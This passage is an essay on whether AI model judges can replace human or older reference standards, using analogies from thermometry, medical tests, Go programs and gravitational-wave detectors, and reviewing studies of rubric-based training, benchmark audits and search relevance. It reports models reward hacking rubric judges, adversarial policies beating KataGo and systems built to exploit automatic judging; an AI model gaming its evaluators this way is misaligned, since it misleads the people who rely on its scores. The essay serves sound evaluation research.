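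3. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point without relying on mercury's expansion. An electrical thermometer, which he had checked against an air thermometer, gave −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers were within half a degree of that.

(−40°F and −40°C are the same temperature.)

Mercury thermometers fail at high temperatures because the glass softens and the mercury boils. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. To convert his scale to Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. His conversion put the melting point of cast iron at 17,977°F, while the modern figure is roughly 2,100 to 2,200°F.

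Wedgwood's critics had no proven thermometer for such temperatures either. They measured how much ice a hot object melted, how much it warmed water, how long it took to cool, or how far air or platinum expanded. Their figures for cast iron ranged from about 1,600 to 3,500°F. Chang argues that each method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that the methods' main strength was their reasonably good agreement with each other.

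Agreement among several model judges is much weaker evidence than agreement among the critics' methods, because the judges may have learned the same mistakes. The critics' methods mostly relied on different physical processes. If platinum expanded unevenly, for example, an object would still cool at the same rate. The methods weren't fully independent, since the ice and water methods both depended on a hot object giving up the same amount of heat for each degree it cools. But no single error was likely to push all the methods far in the same direction.

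The philosopher Eran Tal doubts that scientists can standardise questionnaires about well-being through a similar process. Barwich and Chang are more optimistic about measuring subjective experience, and give the example of tests for loss of smell. In one common test, people identify odours. Someone who fails might be unable to smell them or might have trouble naming them. A second test requires no words. It measures whether a person's sniffing changes when an unpleasant odour is present. If their sniffing changes, they can probably smell. A person's verbal report therefore needn't be the only standard, even for an experience. An equivalent test for the quality of an essay is harder to find.

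### When a better medical test looks worse

Doctors face the same problem when a new test may be more accurate than the one they use as the standard. The epidemiologist Bossuyt notes that researchers have replaced the term "gold standard" with "reference standard", meaning the best method available. Suppose a hospital gives both tests to 1,000 patients:

| | Old test: positive | Old test: negative | Total |
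|---|---|---|---|
| New test: positive | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| New test: negative | 10 | 840 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

When the new test is scored against the old one, it is counted as missing 10 cases and raising 60 false alarms, and it would get that score even if it were always right. In the same way, a model judge that never errs gets a lower agreement score whenever its raters are wrong.

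Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (2008), propose looking at what happens to the patients on whom the new test and the current reference standard disagree. They call the evidence that settles the disagreement a "fair umpire". It can be imperfect, as long as it distinguishes people who have the disease from people who don't and isn't biased towards either test. Examples include how patients fare over time and how they respond to treatment.

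Suppose the disease has no treatment yet, and doctors follow all 1,000 patients for a year. Among patients on whom the two tests agree, serious complications occur in 27 of the 90 positives (30%) and 17 of the 840 negatives (2%). At those rates, of the 60 patients who were positive only on the new test, about 18 should have complications if the new test is right about them, and about 1 if the old test is.

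Suppose 16 do. The share with the disease, f, then follows from:

0.02 + 0.28f = 16/60

This makes f about 0.88, so about 53 of the 60 apparent false alarms were real cases that the old test missed. None of the 10 patients who were positive only on the old test had complications. That would happen about 3% of the time if all 10 had the disease, which is further evidence for the new test.

The umpire in this example is a poor test by itself, because 70% of patients with the disease have no complications that year. It works because the doctors use it on groups of patients and only need to know which test is right more often. Researchers could justify trusting a model judge over its raters in the same way, using an outcome that reveals little about any one case.

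The umpire has to be fair as well as informative. Once a treatment exists, doctors will give it to patients who are positive on the old test. If it works, the 10 patients positive only on that test will do well even if they have the disease, and the new test will look better than it is. Milder disease can also make the result ambiguous. If only 6 of the 60 disputed patients had complications, perhaps 17 had the usual disease, or perhaps all 60 had a mild form. Doctors could then randomly assign these patients to treatment or no treatment to see whether treatment helps.

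Checking only the cases where two tests disagree can't reveal the mistakes that both make. Some of the 17 patients who had complications after two negative results may have had the disease all along.

Cardiologists changed their reference standard for heart attacks by relying more on troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. In the 1990s, researchers found that patients with a positive troponin test had more heart attacks and deaths even when an older blood test was negative. In 2000, European and American cardiology societies made troponin central to the definition of a heart attack.

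### Game programs that win

Chess programs became authorities by beating grandmasters, and didn't have to agree with them. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, spectators who couldn't follow its strategy could still see who had won. Go programs became authorities the same way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and that a newer program, KataGo, then beat ELF OpenGo.

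Computers can also establish the right answer in chess endgames. They list every position with a given set of pieces, mark those that are checkmate, and work backwards to find every position from which one side can force a win. The remaining positions are draws.

For more than a century, many chess players thought a knight could usually draw against two bishops, partly because of a defensive set-up published in 1851. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to examine every possible defence and showed that the bishops usually win, though it can take up to 66 moves. Because the search was exhaustive, its result replaced human opinion as the authority on the question.

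A record of wins is weaker evidence than an exhaustive search. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose neural network it could use to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo searched about 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time.

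The program that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals. Human experts could also learn the program's strategy and use it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Training KataGo on examples of the attack stopped the original opponent completely, but that opponent won 92% of games once it was trained further. After nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender, KataGo resisted the original attack but lost to a new variant 90% of the time. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Most of the reliable new attacks used some version of the ring, which people can easily learn to defend against.

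KataGo's record against professionals is still good evidence about ordinary games. But those professionals weren't searching systematically for its blind spots, as training against a model judge can do. The weakness became visible because the rules of Go decide who wins. If KataGo's own evaluation had decided the games, the weakness could have stayed hidden, because that evaluation rated the ring as safe.

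### A dispute over what counts as a working detector

Scientists sometimes can't agree on a standard for settling a dispute. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have used large aluminium bars to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. He reported about a thousand times as many as the theory suggested. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none.

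The sociologist Harry Collins, who began studying the field in 1972, argued that these failures alone couldn't settle the question. A good detector would correctly show whether the waves existed, so physicists couldn't tell which detectors were good without already knowing the answer they were building detectors to find. Collins called this "the experimenter's regress". In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) recalls concluding that Weber's claims failed partly because certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

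Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, describes evidence that didn't depend on knowing whether the waves existed:

- Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and found that they could detect them. Weber couldn't detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis.
- The critics exchanged data and programs, and checked each other's results.
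- They analysed their own data with Weber's preferred method and still found no waves.
- Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches in data that the detectors had recorded four hours apart.

The pulses worked like planted faults because the physicists had created the signal and so knew the right answer. Collins replies, in Cardiff University's summary of his papers, that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept this calibration. A real gravitational wave might affect the bar differently from an artificial pulse. Weber later argued that the real signals were longer than his critics expected, but the physicist Ronald Drever had looked for longer signals and found none.

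Collins is right that a determined defender can always question whether a test signal resembles the real thing. But evidence can make a claim much less likely without forcing everyone to give it up. Weber had to explain away the pulses, the reanalysed data and the false matches separately, while his critics could explain all three by supposing he was wrong. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) treats the dispute as both social and evidential.

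Physicists detected gravitational waves in September 2015 with far more sensitive instruments. They had tested their analysis by secretly adding fake signals to the data. Collins reports that even these signals took some negotiation to interpret. He expects that physicists will now be able to judge whether an experiment was done competently by comparing its results with a known phenomenon.

### Answer keys that turned out to be wrong

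Human experts have recently had to correct two standards they wrote for language models. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, but said it would complete a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

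Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350. Among the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7. The AI-assisted review therefore pointed to real faults that expert vetting had missed, but Epoch didn't treat its flags as final. Checking a specific objection is usually much easier than finding the error, so people can sometimes confirm a correction they wouldn't have made themselves.

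SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software. It has 500 problems, each of which three software engineers had reviewed in 2024. The model sees a description of the fault, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company audited the set:

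1. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the problems 64 times, and picked out 138 that it didn't solve consistently.
2. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these problems.
3. When an engineer flagged an issue, another team checked it.

OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault properly and still fail. In another, the tests covered three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one. The engineers could settle such cases by comparing the tests with the description, without deciding whether o3 was a better programmer than the people who wrote the tests.

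OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, so it would have found tests that reject correct solutions more easily than tests that accept wrong ones. Correcting only the first kind raises models' scores, and the benchmark ranks OpenAI's own models. The sample also can't show how common flaws are in the other 362 problems.

The flawed tests also revealed that some models had been exposed to the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and linked it to a later release of the software. Passing these tests was therefore evidence of prior exposure rather than skill. Developers could similarly use known mistakes in human labels to check whether a judge has learned to copy its raters.

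OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### Which of these conditions model judges meet

New thermometers and medical tests first had to match the old standard where people had good reason to trust it. Many model judges meet this condition, with their agreement scores as evidence. But close agreement isn't always necessary, since a chess program can beat every grandmaster without choosing the same moves.

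Where a new standard replaced an old one, people also had evidence that didn't depend on either standard. Doctors could see what happened to their patients, and chess players could check every defence. Where the evidence was less decisive, as in measuring the heat of a kiln, several methods with different weaknesses supported each other. Equally good evidence can be available for model judges on resolved forecasts, formal proofs and planted faults, but it is usually missing for open-ended work. Adding more judges is a poor substitute, because they make many of the same errors.

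It also helped when people could see why the old standard had failed. A hand that had just been in hot water might misjudge lukewarm water, and engineers could see that a test required a name the description left out. A judge can help people see such a failure by pointing to a specific mistake they can confirm. A bare score gives them nothing to check, and even a detailed explanation can be wrong.

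Mercury thermometers have much the same faults year after year, so scientists could learn where those faults mattered. Developers replace model judges often, and a new model may have different weaknesses. They also train other models to score well with a judge, which is closer to KataGo's situation than to a thermometer's. When KataGo fails to defend its threatened ring of stones, it loses the game and people can see the mistake. When a judge accepts a wrong answer that nobody can check, its developers may never find out.

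## What would make a judge a reference rather than another proxy

A reference is the evaluator whose verdict prevails when evaluators disagree. A model judge can have this role in one experiment and be the evaluator under test in the next, so giving it the role requires evidence.

A relative reference is better than a named evaluator on a stated task and range of cases, as gas thermometers were better than mercury ones at high temperatures. A final reference is one that no other source can correct. Complete tables of chess endgames are close to final, and so are customers' choices when a company wants to know which reply they prefer. Showing that a judge is better than a particular evaluator doesn't establish it as a final reference, because something better than both may exist.

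### A panel of judges as the upper tier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of judges as a relative reference. They trained language models to answer medical and science questions. A single model judge decided which criteria in each question's rubric an answer met, and answers that met more criteria earned a higher reward. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but had no influence on training. They call this panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

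Every 25 training steps, a panel of three judges checked the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. By the panel's verdicts, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini earned a growing share of its new credits through the training judge's mistakes.

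To support using the panel as a reference, Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores on the "pass" and "fail" cases, and a perfect match is 100.

| Judge | Role | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Weaker training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
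| GPT-OSS-120B | Stronger training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Panel | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Panel | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Panel | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The panel members' scores, from 79.4 to 81.3, are in the range that other studies report for agreement between human experts. The scores give some reason to rank the panel above GPT-4o-mini, but none to rank it above GPT-OSS-120B, which matched the experts equally well. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so their labels don't measure how accurate the panel is on answers from the trained models.

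Mahmoud and colleagues describe the rejection rates as lower bounds on the training judge's errors, because they counted a credit as wrong only when all three panel members rejected it. But the rates are lower bounds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right, and the macro-F1 of the unanimous verdict was also only about 80. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence than either figure alone, if the panel didn't become stricter as the answers changed.

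The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain. These results fit the panel's verdicts, but the check is only partly external because GPT-4.1 applied the rubrics, and it comes from the same developer as both training judges.

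Another check used no judge. The model in training wrote answers with the rubric in view, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A bias shared by all the judges can't easily explain this. But the check measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, and a good answer may need things the rubric leaves out.

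The panel's own verdicts depended heavily on the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three models compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out.

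The instructions for judging without the rubric had a bias too, which favoured the original model. They sensibly told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No doctors compared the two sets of answers, so we can't tell which verdict was better. A reference therefore consists of a model and its instructions, and a developer who changes the instructions has to validate the reference again.

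### What a falling score can and cannot show

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, compared two judges in a similar way. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they call the "gold" judge, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak.

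The proposed remedy is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut raises the reward every time. Late in training, this raised the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain why the curves diverged. To see why, write the upper judge's score as U = Q + B, where Q is the true quality and B is the judge's bias. Between two points in training:

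change in U = change in Q + change in B

If B is constant, U can fall only when quality falls. The argument also covers a judge that passes a constant share p of the criteria an answer meets and fails a constant share q of those it doesn't. Its score is (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)Q, which rises and falls with quality, Q, as long as the judge is better than chance.

But B has to stay constant during training, which can change the answers' length, format and tone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out an upper judge whose errors change with the model's answers.

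Two invented examples show what can go wrong. In one, training lengthens the answers from 300 to 900 words without changing their quality. The training judge adds 2 points for each extra 100 words, and the upper judge deducts 2. In the other, the model learns to add impressive but irrelevant references. Quality falls by 10 points, but both judges overrate the answers by 25 because they reward references.

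| | True quality | Training judge | Upper judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Longer answers | 60 | 72 | 48 | 24 |
| Irrelevant references | 50 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The longer answers produce the pattern that Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of cheating, although the answers are no worse. The irrelevant references make the answers worse, yet both judges score them higher. Both results are possible because the gap between the judges' scores doesn't measure quality. If the training judge's score is Q + A and the other judge's is Q + B, where Q is quality and A and B are the judges' biases, the gap is A − B. A growing gap shows that the biases differ more than before, but not which judge's bias changed.

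In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, answers grew to between 1.6 and 4.1 times their original length. Yang and colleagues report that late in training without dropout, every science answer hit the length limit, and science is where the scores Claude gave fell furthest. A dislike of length probably isn't the main cause of the drop, because the late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which is a real decline, and Claude was checking separate criteria instead of giving an overall impression. The researchers could easily test this by padding early answers to the length limit and seeing whether Claude scores them lower.

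A bias that both judges share is harder to find because it creates no gap between them to investigate. Mahmoud and colleagues chose panel members from three developers to reduce this risk, but say they can't rule it out. Models from different developers make many of the same errors, so the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that the judges are unbiased.

Expert labels from two points in training would show whether the upper judge's bias had changed. If experts label 200 outputs from each point, and the judge errs about as often as in the earlier example of correcting a judge with true labels, the standard error of the change in bias is about 3.4 points. That is precise enough to check a fall of 21.5 points, but not the fall of about 3 points that Yang and colleagues found in medicine.

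### The dispute over search engines

Search engine researchers disagree about whether a model judge can be the standard. They usually test systems with collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). For each search, a person decides which documents are relevant, and a system scores well if it ranks those documents near the top.

In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared these human decisions with those of UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade relevance. They ranked 75 systems with each set of judgments and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on about 5.5% of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments".

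*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) points out that bad systems, which any judge could identify, raise the average. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the model and human rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs of systems. This matters because researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since people had judged only 27 queries.

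One team had also submitted a system designed to exploit automatic judging. It pooled the results of 15 search methods and ranked them using a language model's relevance judgments. UMBRELA placed the system 5th, but the human judges placed it 28th.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results before UMBRELA graded them. Tau among the top 60 systems fell from 0.85 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human judgments. Tau among the top five was −0.40, but that figure comes from only ten pairs of systems, seven of them reversed. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, which suggests that much of the disagreement at the top had little to do with optimisation.

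The reordering also improved most systems' scores under the human judgments. Because UMBRELA was good at finding relevant documents, developers would want to build it into their systems, but it could then no longer serve as an independent check on them.

Clarke and Dietz conclude more generally that "only humans can provide a gold standard". This is reasonable for search engines, whose purpose is to be useful to people. It doesn't extend to judging whether a proof is valid or a drug dose is safe, because people can get these wrong. Even in search, an assessor working from a written description may misjudge what the person who typed the query wanted.

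*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) makes a different argument, that an answer key sets a ceiling on scores. A system loses marks for finding a relevant document that the key missed, so no system can score higher than the key. If a model writes the key, a better model released later will look worse than the one that wrote it. Soboroff accepts that human-written keys have the same ceiling and calls "super-human" scores on such tests measurement error.

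The ceiling is therefore a reason to want an answer key that is better than the systems under test, whether a person or a model writes it. Soboroff allows a model to write the key if it knows more about relevance than those systems do, for instance because its developers trained it on human judgments of the same searches. But Soboroff also asks why anyone with such a good judge wouldn't use it as the system. One reason, given in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), is that the judge might be too expensive to run as a search engine.

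The best evidence for a model judge in this dispute comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* quotes the Bing team's claim that its model's labels "have proved more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) describes the team's method. The team collected careful feedback from people about their own searches, and chose a model and prompt that agreed with it. This feedback was the reference for comparing the model with hired labellers, who had to guess what a stranger wanted. The model did better than some human labellers, but according to Soboroff its labels were still no better than those of a trained team.

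Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how a judge's successful validation can undermine itself. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people on existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems, which do improve. But the new systems resemble the judge, so the agreement measured on the old ones no longer applies. Dietz also describes a "knowledge ceiling": a judge can't distinguish two excellent systems if the difference depends on knowledge the judge lacks.

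Dietz would accept a judge's scores under four conditions:

- The judge is independent of the systems it grades.
- A rubric divides its task into small questions that people can inspect.
- People supply material that a model couldn't have guessed, such as a list of facts a good answer needs.
- People check the judge again in every round of evaluation.

*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends a practical version in which experts write the list of facts and a model looks for them in each answer.

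Dietz adds that developers can build any automatic safeguard into their systems, but can't do the same with human judgment. That difference is smaller than it sounds, because developers already train models on human ratings, and the models learn the raters' preferences and mistakes. Dietz also acknowledges that people find it increasingly hard to supply anything a model couldn't have guessed. Human checks remain valuable, but they are also limited by what the people doing them know.

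### Replacing a human rater by statistical test

Other researchers accept a model in place of human raters if it passes a statistical test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each example, check whether the model or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters.
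3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the rater overall, with a small allowance because models are cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed. The paper concludes that researchers can confidently rely on the labels of a model that passes.

The test assumes that no correct labels are available and uses the other raters' answers instead. Suppose three raters each mark 100 answers right or wrong. On 30 answers, all three make the same mistake because the answers sound authoritative. On the other 70, each rater is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the test sets one rater aside, that rater agrees with the remaining two 87% of the time. A judge that never makes a mistake agrees with them only 63% of the time, so it fails. A judge that copies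 the shared mistake and makes no others agrees with them 93% of the time and passes.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks that the labels still agree about as well as before. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, the mixed labels need at least 0.56.

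Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. The number rose to 95 when each model used whichever of five prompts worked best, though trying five prompts gives an unsuitable model more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues say they are concerned with tasks where human judgment defines the correct label, and they advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little common opinion for a model to preserve.

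These tests are a good way to decide whether a model can replace one more human rater. They can't show that a model is more accurate than the raters as a group, because the group's answers are the standard.

### Conditions for promotion

A developer who wants to put a model judge above its current reference needs a different kind of test. Six conditions seem reasonable:

1. The judge beats the current reference in front of an independent umpire.
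2. The promotion applies to a stated range of cases.
3. The judge shares few errors with the systems it will grade.
4. It still wins on outputs optimised to score well with it.
5. Its version and instructions stay fixed.
6. People can appeal against its verdicts.

When each verdict is simply right or wrong, an independent umpire can test whether the judge is more accurate than the reference by settling only the cases where they disagree. If the judge is right in 60% of those cases, the umpire needs to settle about 195 to distinguish this from a coin flip at the usual statistical standards. If it is right in 70%, about 47 are enough. If the judge and the reference disagree on a tenth of cases, a developer would have to run both on nearly 2,000 cases to find 195 disagreements, but the umpire, usually the expensive part, would need to examine only those 195.

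The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues hasn't passed such a test. They compared it with human experts by treating the experts as correct, which can't show that the panel is better than the experts. They also didn't report which was right when the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed. Experts could settle that by studying a few hundred of those disagreements in detail, without knowing which judge gave which verdict.

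To serve as a reference, a judge needs a stated range that specifies the task, the difficulty and the kind of system that produced the outputs. Dietz writes that scores outside the setting where people checked the judge are extrapolations. A range of "medical questions" is too broad if experts checked the judge only on short answers from older models. A narrower range is easier to defend but may leave out the cases for which the developer wanted a judge.

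A reference judge should share few errors with the system it grades. To test this, a developer can take cases with known answers that the system gets wrong and measure how often the judge accepts the mistakes. The developer should then compare that rate with how often the judge accepts equally subtle mistakes by unrelated systems. Choosing a judge from another developer isn't enough to avoid shared errors, and even a large difference in ability between the judge and the system may not help as much as expected.

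Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the training judge had made, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was almost the same. This suggests that the judges share weaknesses, although both come from OpenAI and another OpenAI model did the sorting. The count excludes any mistake that a panel member also made.

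A candidate judge should be tested on outputs optimized for its score. A developer can train a model against the judge, or pick the best of many outputs by its score, and have the umpire examine the results. The judge passes if it still beats the current reference on them. Ordinary validation would have given little warning of how poorly GPT-4o-mini did as a judge in training. In medicine, its macro-F1 was only 4 points below GPT-OSS-120B's, but by the end of training the panel rejected 65% of the new credits it gave, compared with at most 21% for GPT-OSS-120B.

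Keeping the judge out of training reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. If a developer saves twenty versions of a model and releases the one the reference scores highest, the choice favours versions the reference overrates. Comparing many designs on the same reference creates the same problem, so the developer should limit how often teams can use it.

**A reference judge needs a fixed version.** *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how consecutive versions of three judge models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Updating Mistral-Small from 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, while random selection would have replaced 70%. Version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals one identical score but still wrote a specific explanation for each.

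Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change:

| What changed | Remedy |
|---|---|
| All scores moved up or down, but the order stayed the same | Adjust the scores |
| The order changed | Score everything again with the new version |
| The judge no longer distinguishes between proposals | Don't use the new version for this task |

They estimate that about 200 calls to the judge, on proposals chosen in advance, are enough to tell which has happened. They set the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, but the cut-offs also gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

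A new version can be a better judge and still produce results that aren't comparable with earlier ones. The updates to Qwen and Gemma both increased the difference in score between sound and flawed proposals, but they also changed 37% to 39% of the top group. The developer should therefore keep using the old version until the new one wins its own contest in front of the umpire. Keeping an old version is easier with open models, whose weights anyone can store, than with a commercial service, whose provider may withdraw it.

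A judge that never changes will also become outdated, because systems adapt to it and new systems may exceed its knowledge. A developer can keep one version throughout a comparison and retest it before the next, much as Dietz recommends.

Someone who thinks a judge's verdict is wrong should be able to appeal it by pointing to a specific error and having it checked by a person or an outside test. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see a machine's verdict first usually agree with it, even when it is wrong. A human reviewer should therefore write down her own verdict before reading the judge's.

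Appeals will mostly uncover good outputs that the judge rejected, because developers have no reason to appeal when their system passes by mistake. Someone therefore also needs to examine a random sample of the outputs the judge accepted. If no evidence could ever overturn the judge's decisions on appeal, the judge would be a final reference in practice, whatever its developers called it.

### The objection that this is only a better proxy

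A critic can reply that a judge that meets all six conditions is still a proxy, even if we call it a reference. It has errors of its own, and a system that optimises hard enough will find them.

The critic is right that promoting a judge to a reference doesn't guarantee that its verdicts are true. But human experts can't offer that guarantee either, and requiring it would rule out every reference except those that are correct by definition. A relative reference is useful because it reveals errors in the evaluator below it, even if it makes some of its own. For example, GPT-4 could have exposed most of GPT-3.5's mistakes on the answers that Zheng and colleagues padded to test judges, although the padding occasionally fooled GPT-4 too.

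The objection has more force on cases that nobody can check, because there is no independent way to decide between the judge and the reference. A judge that outperforms the reference on hard cases with known answers may be the best evaluator available for cases without them, and a developer could reasonably use it there. But she would be extrapolating, and should say so when she reports the scores. She also shouldn't count human disagreement with the judge on those cases as human error, because nothing has shown which is right.

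Calling a judge the reference can also do harm, because people may then stop looking for its mistakes. Users of TREC collections might have done so if they had accepted UMBRELA based on a tau of 0.89. Publishing the judge's known error rate with its scores would reduce this risk.

### When people have to choose the standard

Some disputes have no right answer, so no judge can settle them. The panel's disagreement over the medical answers is partly of this kind. Whether a more complete answer is worth three times as much reading depends on who is asking and what they need. Doctors and patients could agree on every fact in the answers and still disagree about which answer is better.

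When there is no correct answer to discover, people have to choose a reference, and the evidence that matters is how they chose it and how they apply it. An exam board, for example, decides how many marks an essay should lose for poor spelling. Students can fairly ask whether the board has the authority to decide this, whether it published the rule, and whether it applies the rule to everyone. A model judge can apply such a rule more consistently than a team of tired examiners, which may be a good reason to use one. Its developers still need to keep the version fixed, test it under optimization pressure and allow appeals, because a system can exploit an agreed rule just as it can exploit a measurement.

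The people who choose a standard may not know exactly what they want in advance. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites work by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they happen to see. The standard will therefore need revision. If the people who set it publish each revision with a date, readers can distinguish a change in the standard from a change in quality.

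They also have to decide whose preferences count. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their test on the whole pool of raters without matching a smaller group within it, and they suggest running the test separately for each group. This can show that a judge represents younger raters well and older ones badly, but not how much weight each group should get.

Many scores mix choices of this kind with matters of fact. A score for a hospital's chatbot might combine whether an answer is the length the hospital prefers with whether the dose it recommends is safe. If the judge reports the two separately, doctors can check the dose against evidence, and the hospital can change its preferred length without appearing to change the facts.
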